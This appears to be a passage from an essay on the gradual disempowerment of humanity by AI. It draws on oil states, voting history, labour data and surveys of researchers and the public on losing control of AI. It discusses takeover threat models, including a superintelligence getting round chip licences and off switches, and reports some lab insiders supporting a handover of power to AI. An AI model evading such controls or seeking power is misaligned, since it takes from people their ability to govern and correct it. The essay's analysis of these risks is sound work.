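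A modest tax would be enough to feed everyone in such a rich economy, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests taxing AI income at more than 50%. But property and tax laws depend on the government that enforces them. Treaties guaranteed the Cherokee their land, and settlers still took it. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI and urges governments to pass it before they lose their reasons to look after their citizens.

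### Does power follow usefulness?

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments that don't need their people should treat them worse. Oil states are the best test, because a government that lives on oil money doesn't have to tax its citizens. The evidence from these states makes the link plausible, but it is disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a study covering a much longer period, going back to 1800 for some countries. They found no general tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on their resources. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil industry from foreign companies and could keep the profits.

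Oil states also show that when a government doesn't need its people, it can keep them comfortable or leave them poor. Citizens of Qatar have little say over their government, but they have free health care and high incomes. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family grew very rich from oil while much of the population stayed poor.

Fear of revolt influences whether rulers share wealth with their people. In early 2011, as uprisings spread across the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and other benefits. Saudis had not become more productive, but the government had more reason to fear them. A government with AI surveillance and robot police would have less to fear, so the comfort of people in today's oil states may not be a good guide to how a powerless humanity would be treated.

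Norway is the usual counterexample. It has earned a fortune from oil and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. By late 2025 its public oil fund held around $2 trillion, more than $350,000 for each inhabitant. But all Norwegian men could vote by 1898 and women by 1913, long before the first big discovery of oil in 1969, so voters already controlled the state when the money arrived. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if people build them first. However, Norway still needs its people to pay income tax, staff the hospitals and serve in the army, so its democracy has never had to survive without their contributions.

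Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced political rights partly to the state's need for soldiers and taxes. Before the First World War, about 40% of British men could not vote. Parliament gave nearly all of them the vote in 1918, when it seemed indecent to refuse men who had fought in the trenches. In 1971 the United States lowered the voting age to 18, after years of sending teenagers to Vietnam.

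The pattern has large exceptions. The British law of 1918 gave women the vote only if they were over 30, which left out most of the young women who had filled shells in the munitions factories. More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, but many in the South couldn't vote until 1965. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 without fighting in any war. Being useful gives people bargaining power, but they often have to organise for a long time before they get anything for it.

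Many people who aren't economically useful do well. Pensioners are among the best-protected groups in most democracies because they vote, and because younger people love them and expect to grow old themselves. Such ties gave some protection, though not nearly enough, even to disabled people in Nazi Germany. The regime, whose propaganda called them "useless eaters", began to murder them in 1939. Relatives and clergy protested, and in August 1941 Hitler halted the gassings, which had killed about 70,000 people, but the killing went on more secretly by other means. The regime still needed the people who protested. If nobody were useful, no one would have relatives with that kind of influence.

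### What has happened to jobs so far

People are still useful to the economy. In August 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported a 13% relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. Two months later the Yale Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole. These findings can both be true because young programmers and customer-service staff are a small part of the workforce. But the figures are more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

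People can also have jobs without having influence. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports on an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles. Supervisors have more power than before if they understand the work and can stop it, but less if they approve a thousand decisions a day without reading them. Employment statistics don't distinguish between the two cases.

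Rising wages would not be a reliable sign of safety either. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow for years as machines take over more tasks, because people become more productive at the tasks that remain. Wages then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. If that is right, workers might be most prosperous just before they lose most of their bargaining power.

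### What would make the loss reversible

People have often recovered power by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920 soldiers seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Workers went on strike, civil servants ignored his orders, and he gave up after four days. Soldiers backed him, but he couldn't run the country without workers and civil servants. A government of machines could, so people would need some other way to influence it.

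People might keep control of something the machines need. For example, the most advanced chips could stop working unless human officials renewed their licences every month. This could work well against moderately capable systems, but a superintelligence might get round the licences or build chips without them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that understand their interests and can keep up with other AI systems. A person with a loyal delegate could contest a decision she could not analyse herself. But she would have to trust the delegate, and the other systems would still have to accept the outcome.

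Early warning would help too. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a general measure of human influence can hide how unequally people share it and which decisions they can still contest. A parliament would therefore need to track these as well. It could also set limits in advance that automatically stop further delegation to AI when crossed, so that nobody would have to win a vote to stop it during an economic boom.

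Such rules have to come early, because taxes on AI, public ownership of shares and legal limits on delegation are all easier to win while governments still need workers and soldiers. They also cost money, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues think restrictions of this kind will mostly delay gradual disempowerment, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

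If nobody is keeping people out of power, recovery may depend mainly on what they still know how to do. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites made it seem unnecessary. It started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites. The skill was easy to revive because the navy still had sextants, almanacs and officers who remembered how to use them. The townspeople could keep a few hospitals, farms and power stations that run without the machines, and practise using them, though this would be expensive and would seem like a waste of money in most years.

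## What researchers and the public say about losing control without dying

Nesov and Greenblatt have thought at length about AI takeover. Thousands of others, from AI researchers to ordinary voters, have answered survey questions about it, but many of those questions group human survival without control together with extinction.

### What AI researchers expect

In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Nearly all of them gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each received one of three versions of the question at random:

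| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The 10% in the second row is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could bring about this outcome, so the second probability shouldn't be higher than the first. The extra detail may have made the disaster easier to imagine. In the 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman similarly found that people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake than others gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

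Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, but there are good reasons to doubt that the result comes from worried people being more likely to respond. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, notes in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

The figures are now three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 it wrote that the results were "coming soon". It is hard to guess how much the answers have changed. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers moved their forecasts of human-level AI 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the question, but their median estimates of the chance of disaster stayed at 5% and 10%. They may have thought the date made no difference to the danger, or they may have written 5% to mean that disaster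 was unlikely but worth worrying about.

Estimates can differ greatly between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard that answered an adapted version of the first question before the event. People who attend events about AI risk are probably more worried than most, however.

The main problem with the question, for anyone interested in whether humanity might survive but lose control, is that it combines extinction and disempowerment in one probability. Suppose one researcher gives extinction a 9% chance and comfortable powerlessness 1%, while a colleague gives them 1% and 9%. Both will answer 10%, although they disagree about which outcome is more likely. Nesov, who thinks permanent disempowerment is much more likely than extinction, would have to give a single figure above 90%.

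The word "similarly" is a bigger problem because it seems to limit the question to disempowerment as severe as extinction. A researcher who thinks life in the town would be perfectly good may leave it out, while one who regrets losing the galaxies will include it. A low answer can therefore mean that the researcher thinks disempowerment is unlikely, or that she doesn't much mind it.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%. That doesn't help either, since nobody knows which category each researcher would have chosen for a future in which humanity survives but loses control for good. To find out, Grace and colleagues would have needed to ask three questions: how likely extinction is, how likely that future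 is, and how bad it would be.

### Polls about control

Pollsters often ask the public only about survival. In September 2026, for example, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in a few polls, they ask who should be in charge.

In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) reports on a poll by Blue Rose Research, which asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Of those surveyed, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. A further question found that 65% opposed a world without work, while 20% favoured it. Teslo published the results on 28 November and calls them a rejection of "AI gone right".

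People may reject a world run by superintelligent AI because they doubt it would go well. They may imagine a harsh ruler, or a kind one that breaks down after a few years. In that case, we would not learn from their rejection how they would feel if it did go well.

The results do suggest that some people object to AI's power more than to its existence. In the same poll, 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. So at least 14% of those polled rejected a world run by superintelligence but didn't say that no such agents should exist. They might accept a superintelligence that didn't rule them, roughly the arrangement Pettit would recommend.

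*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, attacked an earlier Blue Rose AI poll, from March, for leading with the 69% of Americans who thought superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful". The same poll found Americans almost evenly split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. ITIF dismisses superintelligence as science fiction, which is a poor reason to ignore what people think of it. Its better complaint is about a political advertisement Blue Rose tested on respondents, which claimed that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. These criticisms concern the earlier poll, but they are a reason to look for similar results from other pollsters.

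The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results. Respondents answered online between 29 September and 5 October. They read a description of "superhuman AI", another name for superintelligence, and then rated possible reasons not to develop it. Of the respondents, 65% considered the replacement of human decision-making a good reason, and 66% considered the potential extinction of humanity a good reason.

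These answers don't show that Americans think losing control is about as bad as dying out, because respondents weren't asked to compare the two. Someone could call both good reasons not to build superhuman AI and still think extinction is much worse. Also, 23% of respondents called potential extinction a *bad* reason not to build it. A few of them may welcome extinction, but most probably thought it too unlikely to count or misread the question.

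Public support for restricting superhuman AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted none ever, when faster development was also an option. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, instead asked people to agree or disagree with statements. It found that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Opinion may have hardened in the eight months between the polls, but people also tend to agree with statements in polls, and few would want to oppose an off switch.

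In the same June poll, voters' support for a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's depended on the alternative. 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. The AI company employee who spoke to Teslo preferred rule by a benevolent AI to everybody's death, and saw no third possibility. A voter who rejects an AI-run world probably has a third possibility in mind, such as the present world. The employee and the voter might agree about how good each future is and disagree only about which futures are available.

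People also want humans to keep control of smaller decisions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 American adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. For hiring, 34% would let it assist. Many people who want humans to make the final decision use AI themselves, since 27% of Americans do so every day.

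People may want human control for its own sake, or because they expect machines to make mistakes. A Quinnipiac University (2026) poll in March came close to separating these motives by asking who should read a medical scan if AI were proven more accurate. Most people still wanted a human involved, but they might have wanted both a human and AI because each could catch errors the other missed. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the answer as a sign of distrust, even though the question stipulated that AI was more accurate.

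### How many AI safety workers support handover?

Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is higher inside the AI companies. The estimate is one observer's impression. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing her essay on handover, and the people a newcomer meets and remembers are not a random sample.

It is also unclear whom the estimate should include. The employee who saw no alternative to AI rule might count as a supporter or as a pessimist. Someone might also accept Scott Alexander's "Night Watchman" scenario but be horrified by his "God" scenario.

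The journalist Jasmine Sun has described an AI researcher who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after superintelligence. In the interview, which Qureshi summarises, Sun doubts that this view is common within the labs. Her doubt doesn't count against Teslo's estimate, because the researcher thought AI systems more deserving than people, and most supporters of handover deny that. An anonymous questionnaire that described each version of handover would be better evidence than either woman's impressions.

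### How bad people think extinction is

Whether people would put the town in the same class as extinction depends partly on what they dislike about extinction. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and the researchers then asked which difference was greater. Someone who cares mostly about the deaths should choose the difference between the first two outcomes, while someone who cares mostly about the lost future should choose the difference between the last two, because humanity can recover if a fifth of it survives.

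Schubert and colleagues gave different groups different versions of the story. The table shows the share of those with the expected ranking who thought the second difference was greater, and so found extinction uniquely bad:

| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic story | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
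| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors eventually reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

When people consider extinction, most apparently think first of the victims. More of them mind the end of the species itself when the scenario involves no human deaths or reminds them of the future. Their view of the town is hard to predict because it has no victims. They may pay more attention to what humanity has lost, but the victims may have been many people's main objection to extinction.

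The utopia is especially hard to interpret because participants didn't learn who would govern it. They read that humans would live for a very long time in a future without war, crime or depression, "better than today in every conceivable way". This is a fair description of the town, except for the last phrase, which a republican would dispute. Participants may have assumed that humans would govern the utopia, or they may not have cared. If they didn't care, the town would be a large part of what they wanted to save.

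In an earlier study in the same paper, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. This bears on the argument from resources, because people with such a lukewarm view of extra happy lives will probably not grieve much for the trillions that humans might have lived in other galaxies. People who devote themselves to reducing existential risk, by contrast, consistently found extinction uniquely bad. Those who write most about the town may therefore judge it quite differently from the people who would live there.

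*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to China. About 69% of the first American sample and 70% of the Chinese one said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, while more than a fifth in each country called it neither good nor bad. The median American put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. AI researchers gave the same number for a different question, which adds to the suspicion that 5% is a stock answer.

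Neither of these studies varied who was in control. Parfit's method could be adapted to do this by asking people to compare three futures: humans flourish and govern themselves, humans flourish equally under machines they can never remove, and humans are extinct. If most people saw a greater difference between the first and second futures than between the second and third, they would be putting the town closer to extinction than to success. A fourth future, in which people could remove the machines, would test whether participants object to AI government itself or only to its permanence. As the question about medical scans shows, it would be hard to convince participants that the machines would keep treating people well.

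### Consent, votes and right answers

Polls are good evidence of whether people consent, and most Americans would apparently oppose companies or governments handing control to a superintelligence today. Nobody could honestly claim a popular mandate for doing so. But Americans are only about 4% of humanity, and everyone else would have to live under the same superintelligence.

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted the off switch, so a candidate who promised to hand over power for good would struggle in either party. It is less clear whether voters would punish a government that let this happen gradually. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI despite the widespread opposition. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters in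 an October 2026 study opposed companies building it, but that opposition may not decide how they vote.

Coleman and colleagues found that 63% of Americans, when asked only about extinction risk, agreed that reducing it should be society's very highest priority. When another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. If people rank human survival below these issues, they may not give up much to keep humans in control.

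Public opinion doesn't settle whether the town would be a catastrophe. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. This showed how hard it would be to change the law in many states, but it was no evidence that such marriages were wrong.

People's feelings affect how bad the outcome would be for them. If most people hate the thought of living under machines, the generation that goes through the change may be miserable however well the machines treat it. Their great-grandchildren might be quite happy, and a poll in the town might find that 95% of people approved of the arrangement. That wouldn't settle the question either, because the machines could have shaped their opinions, and they would never have governed themselves. Only the generation that went through the change could compare self-government with life in the town from experience,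 since today's voters have never lived there.
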